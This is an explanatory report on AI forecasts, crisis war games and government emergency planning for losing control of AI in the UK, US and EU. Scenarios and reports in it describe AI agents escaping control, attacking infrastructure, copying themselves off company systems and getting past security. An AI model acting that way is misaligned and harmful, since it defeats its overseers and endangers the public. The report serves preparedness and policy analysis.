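| The leader is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | The gap between the top American companies was at most about two months |
| In early 2026, AI automates much of coding | Broadly correct |
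| In mid-2026, China merges its AI projects and gives them priority for computing power | No sign of this |
| China's best models are about six months behind | About seven months behind |
| The leading company can keep out criminal hackers and disgruntled employees | Probably wrong, because its own AI agents can get past its security |

In February 2026 the group estimated that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. By August its estimate was 70 to 90 percent. The result depends on the averaging method. Treating each prediction from 2025 separately would have given 75 or 84 percent in February, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, and the group didn't want them to dominate the average.

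This is a good record for such a detailed story, although the team graded its own predictions and some were already true when it published them. The dates for the scenario's boldest claims have not yet arrived. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within about a year, and correct predictions about revenue and coding agents provide little evidence about whether that will happen.

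### How the dates have moved

By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could take over all coding at a leading company was late 2029, and newspapers reported that he had pushed back his forecast of the end of the world. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays the Guardian's report, gives 2034 as the group's new date for superintelligence. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by April Kokotajlo had brought his date for automated coding forward to mid-2028, and Lifland had brought his forward from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

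The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, had given only a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029.

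They changed their minds because METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. They calculate that AI alone now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, which would put reality five months ahead of the scenario. In August, this speed-up was among the measures furthest behind the scenario. The new forecast therefore depends heavily on one estimate of progress at one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true overall speed-up were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. If it were 1.3, AI alone would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

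Outsiders can't check the estimate well. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but that the company redacted the most important evidence to keep it from competitors. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue against the estimate. Naam argues that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work, and that at OpenAI the length of real research tasks that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than the scenario implies.

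Both could be right, since AI might speed up the testable parts of research while people remain stuck on the messy parts. Naam's data are better evidence about ordinary office work. The feedback loop in *AI 2027* depends on how much the messy parts delay the rest, and neither source settles that. A planner should do any useful work that can be finished in a year, but shouldn't rebuild a whole strategy around the November forecast.

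### Whether scenarios improve decisions

The best field evidence on this is limited and comes from business. René Rohrbeck and Menes Kum (2018) rated how well several dozen large European companies looked ahead in 2008, then checked their results seven years later. The best-prepared companies were a third more profitable than average. But scenarios were only one of the practices Rohrbeck and Kum rated, and well-managed companies may both look ahead more and earn more. Two earlier studies by Phelps and colleagues (2001), of British water companies and IT consultancies, gave mixed results.

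Experiments can better separate cause and effect. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that students who worked through a scenario-planning exercise were less swayed by whether a business problem was worded in terms of gains or losses. But in Philip Tetlock's exercises, scenarios led experts to give probabilities that added up to more than one. So scenarios may help people consider more possibilities while making them worse at judging how likely each one is. It would be sensible to use scenarios to find weaknesses in plans and to get probabilities from another source.

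None of this research involves a catastrophe that can happen only once. A more modest test for AI scenarios is whether they changed a policy. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have widely used its first set of scenarios to stress-test policies, but it is hard to find a public example of a department changing a policy as a result. The office could fix this with little effort by publishing a few cases in which a plan failed in one of the scenarios, along with what officials did about it.

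The best-known reader of *AI 2027* in government is JD Vance, the US vice-president. Antena 3 reports that he seemed to refer to it in a May 2025 interview, and Ekko Noticias' *Un experto en IA predijo que la IA acabaría con la humanidad* adds that he urged Pope Leo XIV to show international leadership on the problem. The neuroscientist Gary Marcus dismissed the scenario as a work of fiction. American policy has favoured growth over safety since January 2025, three months before the scenario came out, so Vance's reading of it can't explain that policy.

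### When a forecast of a race encourages one

In the same interview, with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, Vance worried that if the United States paused AI development, China might not. Nearly the same reasoning leads to extinction in the scenario's first ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues insist they are not recommending anything, but they can't control which danger readers take most seriously.

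The belief that a race is under way can be self-fulfilling. Suppose the American and Chinese governments would each rush to build superintelligence if they thought there was more than a 40 percent chance that the other was doing so. At first each puts the chance at 30 percent, and neither rushes. Then officials in both governments read a vivid story about a race, and their estimates rise to 45 percent, as laboratory evidence on such stories suggests they might. Both governments start to rush, so what each feared about the other becomes true.

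Sarma and colleagues give a benign example of the same effect. Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip kept doubling became a target for the whole industry, because companies believed that any firm that fell behind would lose. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". A shared timeline for AI could likewise help people coordinate safety research and regulation, but it might also help investors coordinate on building dangerous systems sooner.

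A warning can also lead governments to slow AI down. The AI Futures Project now excludes that possibility by forecasting what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This makes the forecasts easier to interpret, since a treaty that slowed development wouldn't show they were wrong, but planners who want to know what will actually happen have to estimate the chance of a slowdown separately.

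Scenario writers could reduce the risk of encouraging a race by describing the alternative in as much detail as the race, including how each country would check that the other was keeping its promises. The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* is a step in this direction. But the same five people decided what both Washington and Beijing would do, and real governments may not behave as they imagined.

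## Crisis games played by officials and experts

In a crisis game, the designers write the opening events, and players who haven't seen the script decide how to respond. *AI 2027* used such exercises as material for its story. RAND runs them mainly to find out what a government would need in an AI crisis but doesn't yet have. Girven, who works on the series, describes its goal as preparedness, not prediction. By October 2025 RAND had run 52 games using nine scenarios. These took about 1,400 hours of players' time, or roughly nine months of work for one person, which is little by government standards.

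### One session of "Day After AGI"

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Each run lasted two hours, and players didn't have to prepare. Between 11 and 14 people acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the national security adviser and chaired the meeting. Each player represented the interests of one office but didn't have to imitate anyone who had held it.

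The story takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. An expert tells the players that a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and the intelligence agencies don't know who is responsible. The players ask questions, discuss options that their fictional staff have drafted, and agree on advice for the president.

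Players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the incident an act of war and wanted to deter a move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so a wrong guess would be damaging. Players therefore looked for steps that would be useful no matter who or what was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

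In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. All four groups wanted to counterattack but didn't know what would work. Their options ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telecommunications networks it would need to coordinate a response. Two groups discussed what to ask of the public. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

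The facilitator then asks the players to reconsider their first decisions, and some groups work out what the government should have done before the crisis. Players wanted a way to shut down particular robots and vehicles with the manufacturers' help, experts who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI model, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing for discussing rogue AI. They also wanted playbooks, or plans written in advance for particular kinds of emergency. Two groups worried about how shutdown switches would affect security and civil rights. An attacker who gained control of the switches could turn off machines people depend on.

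### Gaps that came up repeatedly

In the games covered by the societal warfare report in RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, China exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish among protest, foreign influence and sabotage in time to respond. State and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

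The games in RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic and social disruption involve less violence, but players found similar weaknesses. In nearly every game, they warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment schemes could handle. Income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help. The report recommends emergency spending powers that lawmakers approve in advance and that take effect when job losses pass a set threshold. It also recommends that the government be able to test advanced AI itself instead of relying on the companies' reports.

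*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly funded the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting its own mistake. It also had no reliable way to test the model and had to trust the developer's account of the risks.

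The officials debated whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so pressure on the first developer could no longer contain the problem. Afterwards, the officials wanted to agree in advance on thresholds for declaring a crisis, much like the triggers Sarma and colleagues recommend.

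Doubts about what AI companies and rival countries had built also dominated another scenario, Two Moonshots, which was run six times (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, in *Infinite Potential*). In it, China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and an American company then claims to have reached it already. Players couldn't tell whether either claim was credible. In ten exercises about an AI-designed virus, with 119 participants, the top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, in *Infinite Potential*).

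Of these gaps, governments' limited knowledge of what happens inside AI companies is the best supported by evidence from outside the games. For example, Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study of the company's progress.

### Counting the games and the players

Four of RAND's reports combine the results of many games, but some of the games appear to be in more than one report.

| Report | Games | Dates | Scenarios |
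|---|---|---|---|
| RAND on loss of control | 26 | June 2025 to February 2026 | Business and Civil Society, Cyber Surprise, European Energy, Geopolitics of Energy on the Korean Peninsula, Remote Control |
| RAND on Europe | 17 | October 2025 to February 2026 | Games held in Europe or with European scenarios |
| RAND on societal warfare | 7 | June 2025 to April 2026 | Societal Warfare |
| RAND on economic and social disruption | 26 | April 2025 to May 2026 | Economic Crisis, Business and Civil Society |

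Both reports that cover 26 games include Business and Civil Society, and their dates overlap. They could share as many as 22 games, since at least four of the loss-of-control games used other scenarios. All the European games could also be in one or both of these reports. The four counts add up to 76, but there may be as few as 37 different games. Findings that appear in two of the reports may therefore come from the same conversations. The reports also cover only part of the programme, since RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page gives the total as "hundreds".

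Many of the players were not officials. Of the 50 people who played Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former US government officials and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials played in the same run, while another run had one official among its 12 players. The societal warfare games included law students as well as former federal officials. A wide range of players helps generate ideas, but it makes the games weaker evidence of how a real cabinet would behave.

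RAND's records of the games also leave room for interpretation. In Robot Insurgency, notetakers wrote down the issues, capabilities and playbooks that players mentioned, and any needs the discussion implied. Analysts then compared the notes from different runs. For the report on economic disruption, notetakers used a standard template, and researchers combined the results with an internal AI tool before reviewing them. Smith and colleagues often give the number of groups that raised a point but not the number of players who agreed with it, so a need that came up "in all exercises" may have had the support of every player or of only one in each group.

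### Years of competition in Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising plays out years of competition to build what its designers call radically transformative AI, so it can show how rivals get into a crisis, which a two-hour crisis game can't. Researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began developing it in the late 2010s. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in total, or about four and a half hours each.

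Usually, 8 to 12 players form four teams. Two represent the American and Chinese governments, and two represent technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be almost anything, and divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", a chart showing which advances make others possible. Teams commit to their choices before learning what the others have done, and they can keep some secret.

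The facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for military, cyber and diplomatic strength. Every two turns, a dice roll weighted by events in the game decides the US presidential election. A team that reaches the top of the tree can deploy its AI. Another roll then determines whether the system is safe, and if it isn't, everyone may lose.

Several patterns recurred across the games. Companies told governments that safety was important, then neglected it until late in the game. Each company tended to side with its own government, and teams stole one another's models or research secrets. When one bloc was about to win, the other often attacked to stop it. A few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one team secretly broke it. Games that ended well almost always involved cooperation between rivals, and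 pausing before developing the most advanced systems often helped.

No team delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered this choice in almost every game. This doesn't rule out such delays. If teams chose to delay in one game out of 20 on average, there would still be a 13 percent chance of seeing no delays in 40 games.

### How much the designers decide

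Some of these patterns come partly from the rules. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that they designed the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early. It is therefore unsurprising that governments usually fall behind. The players' failure to act early is more informative, because the rules allowed early action. A game that starts with a race can't show that there will be one, so Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) goes too far in presenting the project as validating fears that competition will lead to the reckless use of unsafe technology.

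Three of the four authors helped to create the game, ran the sessions and supplied the observations for the study. They acknowledge that this may have influenced the stories and the conclusions. They had completed documentation forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied on memory for much of the rest. They also report that running the games made them much more worried about a war over AI. The experiments on imagined events suggest that picturing a war dozens of times could have had this effect even if the real danger were small.

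The results also depend on who plays. Players representing China usually took safety at least as seriously as those representing the United States. But most players came from Europe or the United States, and none of the in-person games took place in China, so this is mostly evidence about how Westerners imagine the Chinese government. The Washington think tank CSIS instead had an AI agent play Beijing against members of two congressional committees in a July 2026 exercise, described in its *Red Kraken*. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. That training may produce a more realistic opponent in a familiar kind of conflict, but there are no records of how China behaves when someone is about to build AGI.

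In Two Moonshots, players who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. An organiser could therefore change the group's advice by inviting different people to play the same scenario.

Games by other designers can help separate the effects of the rules from the behaviour of the players. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game about relations between countries as they develop and use AGI. A newer game, Breakwater, explores when the United States or China might attack the other's AI industry to slow it down. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays of Breakwater. If its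 players often attack a rival who is about to win, as players do in Intelligence Rising, it will be harder to attribute the attacks to one game's rules.

### What the results are good for

Games are most useful for finding problems that someone can check afterwards. Suppose players acting as the homeland security and commerce secretaries each believe that the other can order a company to switch off its robots. A government lawyer can then check whether either is right. One game is enough to expose this kind of confusion, even if the players are atypical and the scenario is unlikely. But the check is essential, because players may think a plan doesn't exist when they haven't heard of it.

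Players can also think of options that the designers missed. For example, an official who has managed a power cut may know which systems staff can still run by hand. RAND keeps its games short and simple partly to hear from many kinds of people, but two hours leaves little time to develop an idea. When Robot Insurgency players needed a list of infrastructure to protect, they started with the government's existing list of critical sectors, although they wanted much more detail about which systems were most at risk.

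Games can't show how probable a crisis is. Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise loss of control because its consequences could be very large, while acknowledging that it is unclear how it would happen. The AI agents were behind the attack in all four runs because the designers wrote the scenario that way. Intelligence Rising can end well or badly, but the proportion of bad endings depends on the rules. If a designer makes an AI system unsafe whenever a six-sided die lands on 1 or 2, about a third of deployments will be unsafe, however many games people play.

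Games also cannot reliably predict what real leaders would do. A player who recommends an attack on China risks nothing, while a president would have secret intelligence, rivals at home and far more than two hours of advice. Even real politicians may behave differently when the public is watching. At a July 2026 war game for members of Congress, which included AI-related attacks on logistics systems, reporters had to leave so that participants could speak more candidly (Defense One, 2026). Privacy probably made the discussion more honest, but it also prevented outsiders from judging it.

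The games also lack control groups. Officials who had instead spent two hours discussing a briefing paper might have noticed the same gaps. Smith and colleagues suggest running Robot Insurgency again with players who can trace the attack quickly, or with better-protected infrastructure. If they assigned groups to these versions at random, they could measure whether faster attribution makes players less likely to threaten the wrong country. That would help a government decide whether the ability to trace attacks quickly is worth buying.

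### Whether a game has changed a policy

There seems to be no public case of an AI crisis game leading a government to change a plan, a budget or a law. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw players become more open to the possibility of transformative AI, but this was the facilitators' impression during and just after the games. Players who take the danger more seriously after a game may still not act on it.

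The lack of a public example is only weak evidence that the games have had no effect. Governments may keep their crisis plans secret, and an official who fixes a problem may never mention the game that revealed it. Shamir and colleagues published their findings only in July 2026, and few governments could pass a law or fund a new testing team within five months, although writing down a threshold for declaring an AI emergency should take less time.

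Organisers could make a game's effects easier to see by asking each government to put a named official in charge of every serious gap the game reveals, then publishing a year later how many gaps that government had closed. Some details would have to stay secret, but the number could be public. Without such follow-up, officials may feel better prepared after a game even though they have only discussed the problem.

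## What government records show about preparation

Nobody outside a government can see all its plans, but laws, budgets, lists of risks and ministers' answers to parliament show a good deal about who is supposed to do what in an AI emergency. These records are worth checking for a named person or body in charge, a budget, legal powers, a trigger that starts the response, and a rehearsal. A plan can fail if any one of these is missing. For instance, an official with a large budget and no legal powers could hire experts to track an AI system that had escaped control but couldn't order a data centre to disconnect it.

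### How the British register scores a risk

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published in July 2026, is the public version of an internal assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It covers 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, including floods, terrorist attacks and the failure of the national power grid. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which describes the worst plausible version and excludes highly unlikely extremes. The scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

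The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials then score the scenario from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2 percent, and 5 means a chance above 25 percent. Scores of 2, 3 and 4 cover 0.2–1, 1–5 and 5–25 percent. For impact, officials consider seven kinds of harm, including harm to people, the economy and essential services, and base the score on the most severe.

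AI would fit awkwardly on both scales. Officials estimate the chance of an accident or natural disaster over five years but the chance of a deliberate attack over two, because malicious threats change faster. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance each year that an AI system attacks the water supply without being told to. That comes to about 2.5 percent over five years, which scores 3, but just under 1 percent over two years, which scores 2. It would therefore move down the register if officials classed it as an attack instead of an accident.

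The impact scale also stops at 5, so a disaster that killed many thousands of people would get the same score as one that killed everyone. Beckstead and Thomas would call this a timid way to treat losses.

### What a high ranking did for pandemics

A risk can rank high on the register without the country being ready for it. For years before Covid-19, the government ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest risks. In the 2017 edition, the worst case for influenza was up to half the population ill and up to 750,000 deaths. The worst case for other new infectious diseases was several thousand people ill and up to 100 deaths. Covid-19 was a new disease that spread like influenza, and it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK.

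In its first report, published in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the country was ill prepared for a catastrophic emergency of any kind and had planned for the wrong pandemic. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was about influenza. The inquiry also found that officials had relied too heavily on single scenarios and had thought more about coping with mass illness than about preventing it.

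Yet on paper the pandemic plan had all five of the things on the list. The health department was responsible for it, the government had paid for stockpiles, public health law allowed restrictions on people's movements, the strategy set out phases of response, and in 2016 officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The exercise exposed serious gaps, but by June 2020 the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations, partly because it had moved staff to planning for an exit from the EU without a deal. A government that lacks one of the five is probably unprepared, but having all five is little evidence of preparedness unless the government also fixes the problems its rehearsals expose.

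Hallett recommended that officials assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk and hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. Officials still use reasonable worst cases in the 2026 register, though they now plan for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. They put its likelihood at 5 to 25 percent and give it the top score for impact.

### AI as a "chronic" risk

AI has no score of this kind. The government scores acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, such as a major fire or a terrorist attack. It treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-term problem, such as climate change or drug-resistant infections, that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life.

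The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers 26 systemic, lasting risks and gives no probabilities, because officials think the usual methods work less well for risks of this kind. Its four pages on AI cover biased decisions, disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks, lost jobs, a possible arms race and the concern that AI may outpace safety measures. They don't discuss people losing control of an AI system, but the Government Office for Science, which helped develop the analysis, has since published a scenario in which that happens by 2030.

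In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, answered for the government but did not say whether it would. He said that AI was already in the register as a chronic risk and that the science department kept its own AI risk register, which included such scenarios.

A second question was about how departments coordinate their preparations for loss of control. Narayan (2026), a science minister, replied in March in *Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, was researching the problem, and that a consortium was distributing up to £27 million for alignment research. Such research may make an emergency less likely, but hospitals would still need to know whom to call during one.

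The July register kept AI in the chronic category. The government added acute risks such as failures of digital systems, cyberattacks on water infrastructure and interference in democracy. It requires the officials responsible for each acute risk to show how chronic risks could make it worse, so AI may raise the score for a cyberattack. If an AI agent attacked a water company, responders could use much of the plan for attacks by human hackers, but they would have no foreign government to deter and perhaps nobody to arrest.

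The chronic category suits job losses and a gradual decline in human influence, but not a system that escapes suddenly. The government already treats slow global warming as a chronic risk and the heatwaves and floods it worsens as acute risks. It could do the same for AI by adding an acute entry for loss of control.

A low probability would not keep an AI catastrophe off the register. The register includes a national power outage, which the government describes as a low-likelihood event. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median forecast of 0.08 percent for an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow, which would score 1 for likelihood, and 1 percent if progress is rapid, which would fall on the line between 2 and 3. Smaller AI disasters are more likely than the one the panel considered and would still be serious enough for a national list.

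### Who could switch an AI system off

By September 2026, Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had proposed a law allowing the state to shut down a malfunctioning AI model in an emergency, because he thought it had no clear power to do so. The government rejected the idea, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model in the UK wouldn't stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere.

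That is true of a model running in Texas, but data centres, hospitals and power stations in Britain could at least cut their own connections to a dangerous system, so it is a weak objection to a power over them. Ministers might already be able to order this under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets them make temporary regulations in a grave emergency. They didn't use those powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, and it would be better to establish how far the powers reach before an AI emergency than during one. The UK Government (2026) has invited views on a review of the Act, which would be a good opportunity to do so.

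According to the House of Lords Library, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has suggested that countries deal with AI models abroad by building matching off-switches and making cloud companies liable for escaped AI running on their machines. A country could introduce liability alone, but matching off-switches would need an international agreement.

The government did more in October, when Kanishka Narayan, by then a member of the Cabinet, announced work to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents. According to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*, he thought a breach of Britain's own cyber defences was probably inevitable and pointed to an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government website. Several bodies, including the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, put their names to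 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), so it isn't obvious which of them would take charge in a crisis.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes a Cabinet committee on AI that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on November 30 and will chair himself. This puts someone with authority over every department in charge of the problem. But the committee also has to promote the benefits of AI, and its members are busy. A more junior official still needs to know which events justify waking them at night.

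### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

The US Congress told the secretary of defence to set up a committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026, in a section of the 2026 defence act reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. It has to draft a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that existed, including AGI, and forecast how they might develop. It must also assess what rival countries are doing and propose safeguards, including ways for people to override AI. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027, and the section expires at the end of that year.

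It is unclear whether the committee exists. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) found no public sign as of June 30 that the Pentagon had formed it or that it had met, and nothing published since then seems to settle this. The law doesn't require an announcement, so the committee may be working quietly. Senator Jim Banks asked the defence secretary for a briefing on it in a March letter that emphasises competition with China (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy*, 2026). The law requires a meeting only once every three months, so even a committee formed on time might meet just three or four times before its report is due.

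Basumallik and colleagues point out that the law provides no staff or money for the committee. Its members are among the busiest people in the armed forces and would have to borrow staff from offices that may have none to spare. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible military use of AI had filled only three of its 10 posts by February 2026.

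Section 1535 also sets no trigger for action, requires no exercises and gives no power over the companies that build the most capable systems. Asking for a policy first is reasonable, but the committee would have only 11 months to put the policy into practice before the law expires. An amendment proposed in June (House Rules Committee, 2026) would assign the work more permanently by making the Pentagon's chief AI officer responsible for preparing for AGI.

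In October, President Donald Trump created another group, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the 120 days began with the announcement on October 4, the report is due on February 1, 2027, one day after the Pentagon committee's. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, helps lead the new group, and the law also makes him a member of the Pentagon committee, so he could at least connect the two.

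According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the task force's reported charter covers how the government should respond to new threats and whether AI laboratories should be legally required to report security breaches and hacking incidents. Such a requirement would give federal planners a possible trigger for action. Critics in Congress doubt that a task force can replace enforceable rules.

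### The catastrophic-risk law of 2022

Congress had already passed a broader law, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which covers events that could set back civilisation worldwide, including pandemics, nuclear war, and accidents or attacks involving emerging technologies. The secretary of homeland security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, must assess the risks these events pose over the next 30 years, add a strategy for catastrophic incidents to federal emergency plans, and test the strategy in an exercise.

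RAND's 2024 assessment covers AI, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. RAND concluded that AI amplifies other catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war and pandemics, and could also destabilise governments and economies or leave people without power over their own future.

This law comes closer to emergency planning than Section 1535 does because it requires an exercise, but public evidence of one that involved AI is hard to find. A strategy written for any catastrophe may also assume that responders can trust their own telephones and computers, but players in RAND's Robot Insurgency game could not trust theirs.

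### Scenarios in the EU's code of practice

The EU leaves most of the scenario writing to companies. Its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to examine four risks from their most capable models: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They write scenarios of how each harm could occur, estimate its probability and severity, and judge whether the risk is acceptable under criteria they set in advance.

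An official European document therefore treats loss of control as a danger that needs its own scenarios. But companies write these scenarios to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, not to plan an emergency response. The reporting deadlines illustrate the difference. A company has up to two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and up to five to report a serious security breach, including a model copying itself out of the company's systems. Those deadlines are short enough for a regulator to learn from the reports, but emergency responders would need them within the first hour.

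The AI Act also lets the European Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. This power would have helped the officials in the FlowGPT exercises, but it wouldn't have deleted copies that had already escaped.

### Emergency plans that researchers have proposed

In July 2025, RAND published a study of loss-of-control emergencies that the British government had commissioned. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, governments and AI developers would first agree on what counts as loss of control and how to detect it. Developers would prepare ways to contain a system quickly and escalation procedures that tell staff whom to alert. Governments would consider making incident reports compulsory and would protect whistleblowers. These are mostly ordinary administrative tasks. Narayan mentioned none of them in his answer about coordination, although the government had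 had the study for seven months by then.

Responders also have to judge how serious an incident is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. A *deviation* causes some harm, but too little economic damage for American officials to count it as nationally significant. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible.

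These degrees could help divide the work. A company might deal with a deviation by itself, while a bounded loss of control would need a national response. But they would make poor triggers, because nobody will know in the first hours whether a spreading system can still be contained, and by the time strict loss of control is certain, it is too late to respond. A useful trigger has to be visible early, such as the discovery that a model is running on computers its developer doesn't control.

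Apollo also recommends that organisations set limits, before anything goes wrong, on where they use an AI system, which tools it has and what it may do with them. A hospital could follow this advice now by letting an AI agent suggest changes to patients' records but not delete the records.

RAND and Apollo set out the duties and warning signs that official plans lack, but only governments can provide the money and legal powers. The table shows how the official cases do on the test, as far as public records allow.

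| Case | Owner | Budget | Legal powers | Trigger | Rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK pandemic plan before 2020 | Health department | Yes, including stockpiles | Yes | Phases of response | Yes, but most recommendations unfinished |
| UK plans for loss of control | Prime minister's committee, since November 2026 | Research funding | General emergency law | None public | None public |
| Section 1535 | Two senior defence officials | None of its own | Policy for the Pentagon only | None | None |
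| US law of 2022 | Homeland Security and FEMA | None in the law itself | Existing disaster law | None specific to AI | Required |
| EU code of practice | Companies, under EU supervision | Companies' own | Commission can restrict a model | Incident reports within days | No government exercise |

### The case for limited preparation

Ministers can defend much of this record. Emergency planners face many other dangers, some of them better understood. Suppose a government puts the chance of a terrible pandemic at 10 percent over five years and the chance of an equally terrible loss of control over AI at 1 percent, and that £100 million would remove a tenth of either risk. Spending the money on pandemics would cut the chance of disaster by 1 percentage point, and spending it on AI would cut it by 0.1. AI should come second unless the money would achieve more there or the disaster would be much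 worse. Preparing for a new danger can also take staff away from work on an old one, as happened when Britain prepared to leave the EU.

Evidence was also scarce until recently. At the start of 2026, the House of Lords Library reported that experts agreed AI systems weren't yet capable of undermining human control, but disagreed about when, if ever, they would be. Narayan's promise in March to legislate where there was evidence of serious gaps was reasonable at the time. But the evidence has changed faster than the plans. By the end of November, Burnham was warning that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction.

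A better reason for not planning in detail is that the plan may be for the wrong emergency. Britain prepared for an influenza pandemic and then faced a coronavirus, and a detailed plan for a robot uprising might be just as little use against an AI system that quietly took over a bank. The British government therefore prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as power cuts and overloaded hospitals. A backup generator works equally well whether a storm, a hacker or an AI agent has cut off the electricity. But general preparations don't help anyone identify an escaped model or contact its developer.

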